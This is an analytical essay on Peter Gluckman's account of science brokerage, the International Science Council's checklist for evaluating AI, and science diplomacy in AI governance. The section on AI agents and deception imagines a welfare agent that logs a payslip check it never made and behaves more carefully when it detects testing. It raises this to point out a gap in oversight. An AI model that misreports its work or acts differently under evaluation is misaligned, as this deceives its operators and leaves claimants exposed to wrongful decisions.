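# Peter Gluckman on science advice and governing rapidly developing AI

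## Gluckman's career and his account of science advice

Sir Peter Gluckman is a New Zealand paediatrician and biomedical scientist who became his country's first Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor in 2009 and later led the International Science Council (ISC), a Paris-based non-governmental body of scientific academies, unions and associations. Outside medicine he is best known for his work on science advice, meaning the people and procedures through which governments obtain and use scientific evidence. In 2023 he and Hema Sridhar wrote a checklist that governments can use to evaluate artificial intelligence. The checklist rests on a view of what scientists can usefully do for a government and what they should leave to politicians, which Gluckman had developed earlier while working on more ordinary problems, such as drug residue on the walls of rented houses.

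### From perinatal biology to the ISC

Born in Auckland in 1949, Gluckman trained as a paediatrician and moved into research on growth around birth. He mainly studied how a baby's environment between conception and birth affects its later development. He has published more than 700 papers, according to WAN-IFRA's profile *Peter Gluckman*. He was dean of medicine at the University of Auckland from 1992 to 2001, then founding director of its Liggins Institute. He left that post in 2009 to become chief science advisor, and served until 2018 under three prime ministers from the two main parties.

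In 2013 the International Council for Science asked Gluckman to consider how the world's government science advisers might form a network. He hosted their first global meeting in Auckland in August 2014. This led to the International Network for Governmental Science Advice (INGSA), in which advisers, officials and academics compare how they bring evidence to governments and train others to do it. Gluckman chaired it from 2014 to 2021, according to the University of Oxford's biography, *Professor Sir Peter Gluckman*. In March 2020 he launched Koi Tū: The Centre for Informed Futures, a think tank at the University of Auckland. According to the launch notice on Scoop, *Sir Peter Gluckman leads think tank focused on critical global issues*, its goal was to counter misinformation and falling public trust with research and evidence-based advice. Koi Tū houses INGSA's secretariat. In Koi Tū's *Informing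 policy*, its staff call themselves knowledge brokers, a term Gluckman defines quite strictly.

The International Council for Science, which represented the natural sciences, merged with the International Social Science Council in 2018 to form the ISC (InterAcademy Partnership, 2021). The ISC had 266 member organisations by late 2026, according to Vox magazine's *Robbert Dijkgraaf is het nieuwe gezicht van de internationale wetenschap* (2026).

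Gluckman was president of the International Science Council for five years, from 15 October 2021 to October 2026. His term was originally three years (International Science Council, 2021). In March 2024 the Council's members lengthened board terms to four years and staggered them, and they extended his mandate to October 2026 to make the change work (International Science Council's *Call for nominations to the ISC Governing Board*, 2024). The Dutch physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf won the election that followed and became president-elect on 30 January 2025 (International Science Council's *ISC General Assembly elects new Governing Board members*). Some reference pages called him president early, possibly because the Council's elections committee put "President" beside his name in a June 2026 list of board members continuing until 2028 (International Science Council's *Report of the ISC Nominations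 and Elections Committee to the ISC Members*, 2026). Gluckman was still president that summer, as the Science Council of Japan's *Meeting with President of the International Science Council (July 13, 2026)* (2026) shows. The handover took place in Beijing in the week of 19–24 October 2026, where Chaube (2026), in *A Better Future for Science?*, describes the members welcoming Dijkgraaf.

At the January 2025 assembly of the International Science Council (ISC), members asked how the Council made sure that they endorsed its publications. Gluckman replied that policy papers should have the members' endorsement but that quick statements did not need it, and he asked the secretariat to think about a procedure, according to the minutes in the ISC's *2025 General Assembly* (2025). The Council's papers from 2023 and 2024 came out before any such procedure, so they should not be read as the agreed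 view of the world's academies.

### Why evidence does not flow straight into policy

Gluckman gives the fullest statement of the theory in *Brokerage at the science–policy interface* (2021), written with Anne Bardsley, his colleague at Koi Tū, and Matthias Kaiser of the University of Bergen. They begin by rejecting a view of policymaking that they think is still common, in which a government identifies a problem, scientists measure it, officials weigh costs against benefits, and the best solution follows. On this view, better science leads to better policy more or less automatically.

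Several things keep scientific evidence from influencing policy. Policymakers have limited attention and often turn to a problem only when outside events force them to. They prefer small changes, because disruptive ones have side effects that voters notice. They rarely act unless the problem interests them politically and someone can offer an acceptable solution that works at scale. Good evidence can also fail because scientists raise an issue before any official is ready to think about it, or after the parties have taken public positions and politicians want only evidence that supports those positions. Scientists also compete for access to policymakers, each with one discipline's part of the answer. Some disputes are about who should bear a burden, and further measurement won't settle them.

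Gluckman and his co-authors divide science advice into evidence synthesis and brokerage. Evidence synthesis combines what several disciplines know about a question, including what they don't know and how uncertain the rest is. Brokerage conveys the result to policymakers and the policymakers' needs to researchers. One body may do both, but they require different skills, and the authors think a well-made synthesis has little direct effect without brokerage.

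### Pielke's roles and the rules for a broker

The word "broker" comes from the American political scientist Roger Pielke, whose book *The Honest Broker* (2007) described four roles a scientist can take towards policy. Suppose a government is worried about nitrate in drinking water. A pure scientist publishes research on nitrate and does not deal with officials. A science arbiter answers their factual questions, such as whether a certain concentration harms infants, but does not advise on what to do. An issue advocate uses the findings to press for one outcome, such as fewer cows. An honest broker sets out the government's options and the evidence on each, and lets it choose. Pielke later added the stealth advocate, who presses for an outcome while appearing only to report the science.

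Gluckman and colleagues have no quarrel with open advocacy by individual scientists, and they credit it with advancing climate policy. They object to it in an institution that exists to advise. They also think Pielke left out the practical side, and they define brokerage by six attributes:

1. The broker matches the synthesis to what policymakers need or have asked for.
2. The broker makes sure that the synthesis is robust, crosses disciplines and draws on the right experts.
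3. The broker makes sure that policymakers understand what the evidence implies.
4. Where appropriate, the broker offers options instead of a specific recommendation.
5. If policymakers require policy advice, the broker keeps the advisers' values and biases to a minimum and states the advice's limits and any bias that remains.
6. The broker takes no part in choosing the policy.

Ten recommendations set out how to do this in practice. Three of them apply before anyone looks at evidence. The broker first checks that someone wants the advice and that the timing is right, since unrequested information usually has little effect. The broker then finds out what the request is for, such as background, a set of options or a verdict on an existing plan, and asks whether the policymaker has posed the right question.

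The next five concern the evidence. The broker assesses what the natural and social sciences can contribute, and where the gaps are. The broker should express uncertainty in forms a minister can use. For untested technologies, this may mean describing the best and worst outcomes in words, because the data won't support probabilities. The broker also judges how far experts agree and explains any genuine disagreement, because a government can't resolve it. The hardest of the five deals with what the philosopher Heather Douglas calls the inferential gap. Evidence never quite proves a claim, so somebody has to decide when there is enough of it, and that decision depends on how bad it would be to wrongly accept or wrongly reject the claim. The authors want the broker to report how strong the support is and leave the judgement about consequences to the policymaker.

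The last two recommendations are that the broker point out trade-offs, including who would gain and who would lose, without favoring one group's values, and present all this in a form that a non-scientist can follow.

The authors disagree with Pielke, who thought of brokers mainly as groups. They expect the broker usually to be one person with a mandate and a team, such as a science advisor, a commission chair or an academy's president, because an effective broker needs early and repeated access. Many academies get to speak only once in the life of a policy. The argument is plausible, but it favours the kind of post Gluckman held for nine years and rests largely on the authors' experience and observation.

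### The methamphetamine report

The authors use New Zealand's 2018 report on contaminated houses as an example of a broker changing the question. Smoking or making methamphetamine leaves residue on walls and floors, and the country was writing a standard for testing and cleaning such houses. In November 2016 the drafters were considering a limit of 1.5 micrograms per 100 square centimetres for letting people back into a house where somebody had smoked the drug, and a stricter limit of 0.5 for other contamination, according to *Assessment of contamination levels in methamphetamine-tested properties in New Zealand*.

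Ministers asked Gluckman's office whether the standards were right. Gluckman's team asked what the limit was for, whereas a science arbiter would have treated this as a toxicology question and given a number. A cautious limit may make sense as the target for cleaning a house known to have been a drug laboratory. Applied to every house on the market, the same limit triggers expensive work in homes where someone once smoked the drug. On this view, the useful question was whether anyone needed to test at all.

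Bardsley, Low and Gluckman published *Methamphetamine contamination in residential properties* in 2018. As the NZ Drug Foundation's *In the wake of the meth testing scam* summarised it for homeowners and landlords, Gluckman found that the old limits were far too low for screening all houses and that residues at those levels posed no health risk that required a clean-up. He advised raising the screening threshold tenfold, to 15 micrograms. A later review for the housing ministry by ESR (2022), a government research institute, judged 15 micrograms an appropriate clean-up target for houses that test above it, because exposure would stay below the dose that toxicologists consider free of appreciable risk over a lifetime.

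The toxicology is less settled than that suggests. Australian researchers have reported breathing problems, poor sleep, headaches and other effects among people living in contaminated houses, including some houses with levels near Australia's guideline of 0.5 micrograms. They also found the drug in the hair of some residents, including children. Residents' reports of symptoms can't by themselves show that the residue caused them, which is an example of the inferential gap. A limit that is too high may leave some families living with a hazard, while one that is too low leads owners to strip safe houses and forces tenants to move out. Choosing 15 as the limit involves weighing those errors against each other, at least roughly.

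The case also fits the definition of brokerage less neatly than the paper suggests. Gluckman recommended a single threshold rather than giving ministers several options and explaining the consequences of each. The words "where appropriate" in the fourth attribute allow this, and a minister facing anxious landlords probably wanted a figure. But the method's best-known success came from reframing the problem well and then making a firm recommendation, which differs from widening ministers' choices and leaving the decision to them.

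### Can a broker keep values out?

Gluckman and colleagues say that values affect what scientists study, how they study it, and how they draw conclusions from their findings. They call the unbiased broker "a normative ideal which we can never fully live up to", and ask brokers to get as close to it as they can and to admit where they fall short.

That concession applies better to the evidence than to the options. Someone has to choose which options to list, and the authors advise brokers to remember that disruptive solutions are unlikely to be accepted. This is sensible if the aim is to be heard, but it means that the options a government considers depend partly on what it will tolerate, and a minister reading the list can't see what was left out.

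Researchers who studied water planning in Canterbury, on New Zealand's South Island, found this happening. They trace the popular New Zealand version of the honest broker to Gluckman's statements of 2014 and 2017, and criticise it for treating science and policy as separate communities with a gap for a neutral go-between to fill. In 2018 they interviewed five people who led technical teams for local committees that were recommending limits on water use and pollution. The regional council had given the five the role of broker, and most tried hard to do it as Gluckman described. They took value judgements out of their language, and some gave the committees colour-coded tables showing how each scenario would affect what the community had said it cared about.

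The brokers did not stay detached. Planners wanted a single number for the plan, while scientists listed the reasons why no number was certain, so the brokers had to decide how much uncertainty to pass on. One called this an "80/20 thing", and another called translation "bloody risky". There was no time to develop five options if the council would realistically adopt only two or three, so the team leaders judged where the effort should go. One of the five brokers rejected the label, saying that values were always shaping decisions in the background.

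Five interviews in one region can't show how often this happens, and one of the five interviewees was a researcher on the study who had done the job herself. But the criticism that a broker cannot avoid selecting doesn't depend on numbers, and the Canterbury cases make it hard to deny. The 2021 article partly answers it by recommending that brokers involve stakeholders in producing the evidence and forming the options. In a more recent interview, summarised in Koi Tū's *Science advice in a changing world*, Gluckman asked for "clarity about values", which is easier to achieve than keeping values out altogether.

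The authors say that scientific input has most effect early, while officials are still framing a problem. They add that much of this advice is informal and confidential, because exposing it too soon would damage trust, and they accept that transparency is effectively limited to formal reports. Outsiders are therefore least able to check the broker's values when those values probably matter most. Publishing a record of the options considered and dropped, once the government has decided, would help, but the ten recommendations don't include this.

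An adviser who acts as a broker in office may take sides after leaving it. In a 2018 discussion paper on youth offending, written as chief science advisor, Gluckman reported that boot camps for young offenders do not work. In November 2022, when he no longer held the post, he publicly criticised an opposition leader's plan to bring them back and argued for early intervention and mental health services instead. His own rules allowed him to do this as a citizen and scientist. However, a politician whose plan he criticised might still wonder how neutral his earlier advice had been, and his account of science advice offers little to answer that suspicion except the adviser's reputation for integrity.

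The authors did not claim to know whether governments with brokers make better decisions. They thought it was too early to judge the different models of science advice, even with the pandemic as a natural experiment, and pointed to a tracker that INGSA had built to record which evidence governments cited for their COVID-19 measures.

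## The International Science Council's checklist for evaluating AI

In October 2023 the ISC published a list of things to consider before using or regulating a new technology, with AI as the main case. Gluckman drafted it with Hema Sridhar, a former chief science adviser at New Zealand's Ministry of Defence who had moved to the University of Auckland. A revised version followed in April 2024. Both versions are mainly one long table of questions. Gluckman's rule that a knowledge broker informs a choice without making it applies here too. The authors supply the questions, and whoever uses the table has to answer them and decide what to do.

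### Why the ISC declined to act as assessor

The checklist grew out of a more ambitious proposal that the ISC become an independent assessor of fast-moving AI technologies. Gluckman said in *Speech at the launch of international technology framework*, given in Paris in April 2024, that leading scientists had approached him with the idea about eighteen months earlier. He found it "superficially appealing", but after discussions in New York, Geneva, Paris and Brussels, he and his colleagues judged it impractical.

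He gave no reasons, though some are easy to guess. An assessor would have needed access to companies' private models and enough technical staff to keep up with new releases, both of which would be hard for a membership body to secure. Other bodies, including a UN scientific panel on AI, have since taken up similar work.

Gluckman did not name the scientists either. In March 2023, Rees, Sondhi and VijayRaghavan (2023), in *G20 must set up an international panel on technological change*, urged India to use its year as G20 host to start an international study of rapid technological change. The ISC thanked all three for their help with the checklist, but that doesn't show that they made the request. The International Science Council's *A framework for evaluating rapidly developing digital and related technologies* (2023) gives a slightly different account, in which academics and policy experts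 had proposed that the ISC produce and maintain a checklist, and the Council had also considered running an assessment process.

UNESCO, the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries) and others had already published broad principles for AI. Gluckman thought such principles were easy to write and had little practical effect. He also thought it "almost meaningless" to discuss regulation in general terms when the technology moves so fast and nobody has settled what to regulate or why. He and Sridhar call the space between principles and rules an "ontological gap", meaning that an official who agrees that AI should be fair still doesn't know what to examine.

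### The two frameworks behind it

Most of the table comes from two older documents. The first is *Understanding wellbeing in the context of rapid digital and associated transformations* (Gluckman and Allen, 2018), which began when the OECD asked INGSA, which Gluckman then chaired, to study digital technology and wellbeing. It has three tables, on the self, social life and civic life. Each row describes how something used to work and how it is changing, then lists opportunities and unintended consequences in separate columns. In the row on autonomy, people who once learned to make decisions through training and experience now rely on automated aids. They may reach mastery sooner but may also lose skills.

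Researchers and officials tried out the tables at a London workshop in April 2018. They identified five areas that existing measures of wellbeing neglected: child development, mental health, social inclusion, security and governance. They also noted that for some rows it would be hard to show that a digital technology had caused the change.

The second document, from the OECD (2022), classifies AI systems themselves along five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, and its task and output. The classification was meant to help policymakers distinguish between systems such as a virtual assistant, a self-driving car and a program that recommends videos to children, since these carry different risks and may need different rules.

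Gluckman and Sridhar combined the two and added items of their own, including several on geopolitics. The 2018 tables had separate columns for benefits and harms, but the ISC's table has a single column of questions. In the 2024 version, the row headed "Opportunities for self-expression and self-actualization" has two questions, which concern self-doubt and false claims of expertise. Both come from the 2018 column of harms. The row omits the benefits that Gluckman and Allen had listed beside them, such as greater freedom of expression and easier entry into a line of work. The omission is probably an accident of condensing the tables, but it is odd because Gluckman and Sridhar want users to weigh good against bad.

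### What the table contains

The International Science Council's *A guide for policy-makers* (2024) has 74 rows in nine groups, compared with 66 rows in the 2023 paper. Each row lists a criterion with one or more illustrative questions.

| Group | Rows, 2023 | Rows, 2024 | A question from the 2024 version, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 14 | 16 | Can users opt out, or challenge and correct the output? |
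| Society | 7 | 6 | Does reliance on the system's decisions exclude some groups? |
| Economic context | 7 | 9 | Would a breakdown disrupt essential services? |
| Civic life | 4 | 7 | Whom can people hold accountable for an algorithm's bad outcomes? |
| Geopolitics | 6 | 7 | Could a state or company use the data to control another country's population? |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | Does the system use more energy than its efficiency gains save? |
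| Data and input | 9 | 9 | Is the dataset representative and complete enough? |
| Model | 12 | 12 | Does the model acquire new abilities in use? |
| Task and output | 6 | 6 | How autonomous are the system's actions, and what do humans do? |

Users of the checklist must examine every item and treat none as a priority, although they may quickly set aside items that turn out to be irrelevant. In Paris, Gluckman compared this to a pilot's checklist, which the pilot must go through even if she thinks there is nothing to ask.

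The comparison with a pilot's checklist explains the purpose of the ISC's checklist well, since people skip steps when they feel sure. But the ISC's questions are open and no answer stops a project, whereas each item on a pilot's checklist has a known correct answer and a wrong one can keep the aircraft on the ground.

The 2024 guide lists seven uses. Governments could build a shared vocabulary for a national AI strategy, prepare the impact assessments that the EU's AI Act requires of some organisations, scan for future risks, test ethical principles, or look for gaps in existing law. They could also use the table when adopting AI themselves and when discussing it with the public. Sridhar suggested another use in Koi Tū's press release *Call for framework to evaluate new AI tech*. An assessor would record today's answers and return in a year or two to see which risks had appeared. She thought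 this would bring "a layer of objectiveness" to a subjective field. A dated record would make an assessor easier to hold to account, but two assessors could still answer the same question differently.

### How much danger Gluckman sees

Gluckman and Sridhar describe the claims made for and against AI as "often hyperbolic" and hard to assess. But they write that some harmful consequences "could be existential in magnitude" and that enough credible experts have spoken up to justify "a relatively precautionary approach". They don't define that phrase, which a regulator could read as grounds for compulsory testing before release or as a reason to keep watching.

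In public, Gluckman has mostly argued against extreme views of technology. He said in October 2023 that the conversation had to go beyond predictions that a technology would create a nirvana or destroy the world, and that people always use technologies for both good and bad purposes. RNZ's *'Good and bad purposes' of new tech examined in new report* (2024) carried almost the same words at the launch of the guide. Earlier, as chief science advisor, he had argued in *The Digital Economy and Society* that virtually all technologies bring benefits and risks, and that digital ones stand out for their speed, scope and pervasiveness.

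The headline of Dunkley's article on the New Zealand news site BusinessDesk, *AI 'as dangerous as a nuclear bomb', says Peter Gluckman*, gives a very different impression. The article opens with another subject, Gluckman's warning that news publishers may struggle to make AI companies pay for their content. The comparison with a nuclear bomb doesn't appear in the two ISC papers, the Paris speech or his statements in Koi Tū's release. In his closest remark in those sources, he contrasted today's concerns with weapons, saying that "negative" used to mean that a technology would produce "a bomb or a weapon" and now means what the technology will do to society and to mental health. He may well have used the phrase to a reporter, but the headline is too weak as evidence to cite as his estimate of the risk without the sentence it came from.

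The harder problem is that an official could complete the whole table without considering the danger that Gluckman and Sridhar warn about at the start. None of its 74 rows concerns an existential harm or any other catastrophe. The closest are a row on whether a system has military as well as civilian applications and a rather vague one on whether AI could change the course of human evolution.

### What changed between 2023 and 2024

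The revision added ten rows and removed two. The new rows include the scientific system (research integrity and trust in science), Indigenous knowledge (whether AI could corrupt or misappropriate it), dual use, a system's energy source, and social licence (whether the public accepts a use, beyond whether it is legal). Others cover the digital divide, the fragmentation of the global order, interoperability, self-expression and people's dependence on machines. The International Science Council attributed the changes to feedback and to growing concern about the integrity of legal, financial, educational and knowledge systems.

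The two deleted rows covered equity and trade agreements. The new rows on interoperability and the digital divide only partly replace them. The 2023 equity row contained a question about economic, social, educational and geographical inequality, while the digital divide row covers only digital inequality.

A smaller deletion matters more for AI. The 2023 row on evaluation included the question of whether methods exist to "deal with unforeseen emergent properties", meaning abilities or behaviour that nobody predicted. The 2024 row covers only methods for evaluating a system's output, in the same words as the OECD classification. The guide's background section still includes a warning that some properties may become apparent only after release, but the table, which is the part an official would copy into a spreadsheet, no longer covers them.

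The ISC also reduced its commitments. In 2023 it proposed to "produce and maintain" the framework, but in 2024 it proposed only to produce it. The first paper raised the possibility of a diverse expert working group, depending on the response. ITP's *NZ researchers propose framework to bridge gap between AI principles and governance* (2023) reported this plan to New Zealand's IT profession. The second paper has no such plan, and although it describes the framework as "adaptive and evolving", it doesn't make anyone responsible for updating it.

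They also turned down a suggestion to add case studies. They wrote that these would take a great deal of work and might narrow how different groups saw the framework, so policymakers and local experts should do them instead. The work involved is a fair reason. The worry about narrowing is less convincing, because two or three contrasting cases would have shown the framework's range. Without case studies, nobody has demonstrated that the framework helps people notice things they would otherwise miss. The International Science Council still became bolder in its publicity. *Unlocking the Future* (2024) advertises "a validated taxonomy of issues", whereas the guide treats a validated taxonomy as something yet to be established.

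### An invented example: a welfare agency

Suppose a welfare agency wants an AI agent to process claims for housing support. The agent would read applications, request missing documents, approve or refuse simple claims and send the rest to staff. This example and all its figures are made up.

In the first rows, the agency must list who is affected, including claimants who rarely use a computer. It must also say whether they can ask for a human instead and how they would challenge a refusal. The rows on labour and de-skilling cover the effects on caseworkers, who may lose the ability to judge difficult claims once they stop seeing easy ones. Under economic context, the agency must consider whether people would miss their rent if the system failed. Under civic life, it must identify who is accountable for a wrongful refusal.

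Some of the less obvious rows are useful. The geopolitical rows prompt evaluators to consider who else could access the claimants' data if a foreign company hosts the agent. The data rows prompt them to check whether past claims include enough people with irregular earnings. The technical rows cover whether the supplier can change the model after purchase and how much the agent may do before a person looks at the case.

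Suppose a trial finds that staff take 30 days to decide a claim and wrongly refuse 1% of valid ones, while the agent takes 3 days and wrongly refuses 2%, mostly from people with irregular earnings. With 100,000 valid claims a year, the agent would pay 98,000 people about four weeks sooner and wrongly refuse 2,000, which is 1,000 more than staff would.

The table has helped the agency find these facts, but it can't settle whether the agency should go ahead. It has no weights for comparing faster payment with wrongful refusal, no error rate above which the agency should stop, and no rule for combining the answers. Taken literally, the instruction to give no item priority makes the source of the data centre's electricity as important as a family's rent. Counting the rows that raise concern wouldn't work either, because they overlap. The loss of caseworkers' skills could be counted three times,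 under labour, autonomy and human–machine interaction.

Gluckman and Sridhar can answer that they offer the framework to "underpin" assessments that governments and others design, not as a regulatory regime. Gluckman said in Paris that it was meant to be neither dogmatic nor definitive. On his account of science advice, it is for a minister to decide how many wrongful refusals are worth a month's faster payment, because that is a question of values. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), by other writers, sets a similar limit on its framework for guiding policymakers' responses to AI systems, stating that it is not a tool for benchmarking or certification.

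The reply is fair but incomplete. The authors also suggest that governments could use the framework to "define appropriate risk thresholds", but they offer no procedure for doing so. They could have left the value judgements to ministers and still shown how to set out a trade-off, as Gluckman's own rules for brokers require. The table also contains no evidence on how likely each problem is. For that, an official would have to turn to a source such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which independent experts summarise what researchers know and do not yet know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI.

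### AI agents and deception

Several rows of the table are still useful. AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the table already had questions about autonomy, human oversight and systems that combine several tasks. Another row covers whether anyone can predict "capability jumps", which are sudden gains in what a model can do, or scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. Other rows are no longer useful because nearly all leading models are statistical and generative, so questions about those properties rarely distinguish between them.

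The most serious gap is that no row covers a system that deceives the people who operate it. The row on manipulation covers disinformation and users' identity and values, and the row on transparency covers the information users receive. Suppose the welfare agency's agent records that it checked a payslip it never opened, or applies the rules more carefully when it detects a test. The agency could then give reassuring but wrong answers on evaluation, oversight and transparency. The deleted words about unforeseen properties might have prompted someone to look. A row on whether a system could mislead its operators or behave differently when tested would be easy to write, and any user can add one to the editable version.

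### Reception and use

The ISC launched the guide in Paris on the evening of 22 April 2024, at a reception that New Zealand's ambassador to France hosted for Judith Collins, New Zealand's science minister. OECD science ministers were about to meet in the city, and the ISC planned to share the guide at their working lunch on AI.

The ISC wrote in 2023 that the people it consulted had "generally endorsed" the checklist approach, and in 2024 that the discussion paper had won "significant support from many experts and policy-makers". It thanked many of the people it consulted by name for their comments, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the statistician David Spiegelhalter, but that doesn't mean they endorsed the result. The guide contains no count of the responses or record of who supported what.

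Outside the ISC, the checklist has received publicity but little scrutiny. Wright (2024), in *Kiwi researchers launch global emerging tech framework*, described the guide for a technology trade audience, largely in the words of Gluckman and the guide, and did not test it. The International Society for Digital Earth reposted the Council's announcement. Scholars have made some use of the older INGSA report, but that is not evidence for the checklist. Burr and Floridi quote the report on how digital technologies change human values as well as material circumstances.

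No government, regulator or company appears to have published an assessment made with either version. Some may have used the spreadsheet privately, since anyone can download it and nobody has to report back.

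## Science diplomacy and who should assess AI internationally

The ISC declined to assess AI itself, so it remained unclear who should do so for the whole world. Gluckman has approached that question through science diplomacy, which uses science in relations between states and diplomacy to advance science and shared goals. His main statement on it is an article with Vaughan Turekian, a former science adviser to the US secretary of state who had moved to the US National Academies. In *Science Diplomacy and the Rise of Technopoles*, Turekian and Gluckman (2024) argue that science diplomacy has to change because the conditions in which it developed are disappearing.

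### The case for a different science diplomacy

The argument begins with the retreat of globalisation. After the Cold War, governments assumed that trade under common rules would lower tensions and help them act together on shared problems. Economies became more intertwined, but tensions grew. China, which had actively promoted scientific collaboration, became more self-reliant.

Governments can also no longer separate some new technologies from trade and defence. Many have replaced their commitment to open science with the formula "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Turekian and Gluckman doubt that export controls are precise enough to protect national interests. They coin the term "technopole" for a power defined by its approach to technology as much as by its ideology.

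Some platform companies complicate this further by avoiding national rules and taking advantage of a weak and divided multilateral system. For example, the authors write that Elon Musk, who owns the satellite network Starlink, overrode US interests in the war in Ukraine.

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol committed countries to cut greenhouse gases, but Americans had not agreed among themselves on climate action, and the treaty made little headway in the United States. Turekian and Gluckman infer that science diplomacy loses influence when it ignores security and economic priorities, and so must both serve national interests and address shared problems.

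The premises support the claim that diplomacy fails if it ignores national interests, but not the conclusion that one practice can serve both aims when they conflict. A government that believes it is winning a race in AI may see little to gain from common limits. In his 2025 address *Science Diplomacy and the Global State of Affairs*, Gluckman said that governments "will do what is in their interest" and that the task was to make them and their voters think further ahead. He did not explain how to do that when rivals fear falling behind next year.

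### Alliances and standards

One of the article's four proposals is that countries with similar values work together where the whole world can't agree. Its main model is AUKUS, a security pact under which Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States are developing submarines and collaborating on AI, quantum technologies and hypersonic weapons. Turekian and Gluckman think AUKUS could be the template for a wider Pacific bloc with free trade in technology. They also cite the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which is influential well beyond Europe.

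The GDPR and AUKUS work in nearly opposite ways. Any company can comply with the GDPR and any country can copy it, whereas AUKUS members share with one another what they withhold from everyone else. A Pacific bloc modelled on AUKUS would give China another reason to build its own chips, models and rules. Anyone applying the 2024 guide to the proposal would have to consider its row on the fragmentation of the global order. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also warned that without a common baseline "fragmentation wins" and regions end up with incompatible policies and technical standards, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026).

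Another proposal, standards-setting, could offset some of this damage. Scientists have long helped to write the standards that trade depends on, and Turekian and Gluckman want them to help coordinate AI standards among governments and companies. They name two bodies that set standards for data, the World Data System and CODATA, the ISC's committee on data. Such bodies could probably help developers document a training set, but they have less to offer on whether an AI agent obeys its instructions, and technical organisations such as ISO already write AI standards. Rivals are most likely to agree on standards where both gain from compatibility, such as a common format for reporting accidents, and least likely to agree on a test that might keep one side's best model off the market.

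### Track 1, track 2 and the Antarctic precedent

Diplomats call formal dealings between governments track 1, and informal contact through scientists and other non-officials track 2. Turekian and Gluckman want more work that combines the two. Under President Obama, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences, which is not part of the government, helped mediate the rapprochement the government wanted with Cuba.

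Their precedent for influence in the other direction is the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme sponsored by the ISC's forerunner. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War took part, and much of the work was in Antarctica. They write that it "resulted in the Antarctic Treaty", which twelve governments signed in 1959. The treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, protects freedom of research and sets aside disputes over territory. "Resulted in" slightly overstates the scientists' role, since governments negotiated the treaty and had their own reasons to avoid a contest over Antarctica. But the research had shown them that cooperation was possible and worth protecting.

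The Antarctic precedent applies poorly to AI. Governments paid for most Antarctic expeditions, so an agreement among governments bound nearly everyone who mattered. There was also little money being made in Antarctica. In 2025, by contrast, private companies produced 91% of notable AI models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly. The treaty also lets its members inspect one another's stations, whereas AI developers decide most of what outsiders learn about their systems. The panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

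The article's second example fits better. The ISC's forerunner co-sponsored a conference in Villach, Austria, that led to demands for political action on climate change and then to the UN climate convention. Private industry was central to that problem too. But climate scientists could measure carbon dioxide in the air without an oil company's permission, while researchers need the owner's consent to examine a private AI model. Turekian and Gluckman also call the world's response to climate change inadequate.

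In *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025), the Royal Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) consider Cold War precedents less relevant during today's wars. They point out that countries now compete over the poles, the deep sea and space, which used to be left largely to scientists. They agree with Turekian and Gluckman that technology companies have become diplomatic actors with aims of their own.

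They differ more on what science diplomacy is for. In 2010 the same two societies described it mostly through its successes. They now call it a tool that a nation or organisation uses to reach its objectives, which others may see as good or bad. By that definition, an AI company that sends its researchers abroad to argue for weaker rules is practising science diplomacy. Turekian and Gluckman write that it has an "existential imperative" to help the world work together. The societies' version is less inspiring but more useful, because it prompts people to ask whose objectives an exchange serves. The societies also warn against blurring the roles of scientist and diplomat, which is the main hazard of mixing the tracks. A scientist who has carried messages for a government may find it harder to persuade the other side that her evidence is unbiased.

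### The ISC as a trusted broker

The remaining proposal is to rely on institutions that all sides trust. The article's main example is the ISC, whose member academies come from rich and poor countries and from rival powers. Gluckman was the ISC's president when he wrote this, and Turekian worked for the National Academies, whose part in the Cuban talks the article also praises. These ties are a reason to discount the recommendation a little.

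It is uncertain whether rival countries would see the International Science Council (ISC) as neutral. Turekian and Gluckman concede that national scientific communities try to prove their worth to the governments that fund them by supporting national goals. The ISC's *Activity and Achievement Report* (2025) lists its funders for 2022–2024, which include France (its host country), the US National Science Foundation, the China Association for Science and Technology and the governments of Australia and New Zealand. With so many funders, no single one can easily control the ISC, but the ISC also has a reason not to offend any of them, for instance by finding that a country's leading AI model is unsafe. It is therefore better placed to bring rivals together than to publish a finding against one of them.

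Others considered the ISC for a larger role. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which followed a workshop in July 2024, named three possible hosts for an annual report on the risks of advanced AI: the network of government AI safety institutes, the OECD and the ISC. It described the ISC as having "less geopolitical baggage" but weaker funding. The ISC did not take the report on.

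The Council's actual work in AI governance was more modest. In 2021 its members resolved that it should become a trusted adviser to international policy organisations, and it later appointed a liaison in New York to strengthen its work with the UN. Gluckman and the chief executive, Salvatore Aricò, wrote in the activity report that the Council had contributed "valuable insights" on technology governance through partnerships with the UN, the OECD and the EU. The checklist is the clearest result of this work on AI. The Council could offer ideas and bring people together, but it had no formal power over what governments did.

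In his 2025 address, Gluckman blamed some of the difficulty on "egotistical positioning" by intergovernmental bodies towards non-governmental ones. He admitted that scientists had "institutional egos" too, and asked for a more unified voice from science. A single voice would be easier for the UN to hear, but on AI it could mislead, because the experts disagree. Yoshua Bengio said at the February 2026 session that scientists don't always agree on what to expect from AI or even on how to interpret existing research. Gluckman's rules for brokers require them to report such disagreement.

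### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. Guterres said in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that there were more than 2,600 candidates. The 40 members serve unpaid three-year terms in a personal capacity, under the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. They first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

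The panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in an annual report, with shorter briefs on urgent subjects. It must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, which is close to what Gluckman means by evidence synthesis. The resolution excludes military AI.

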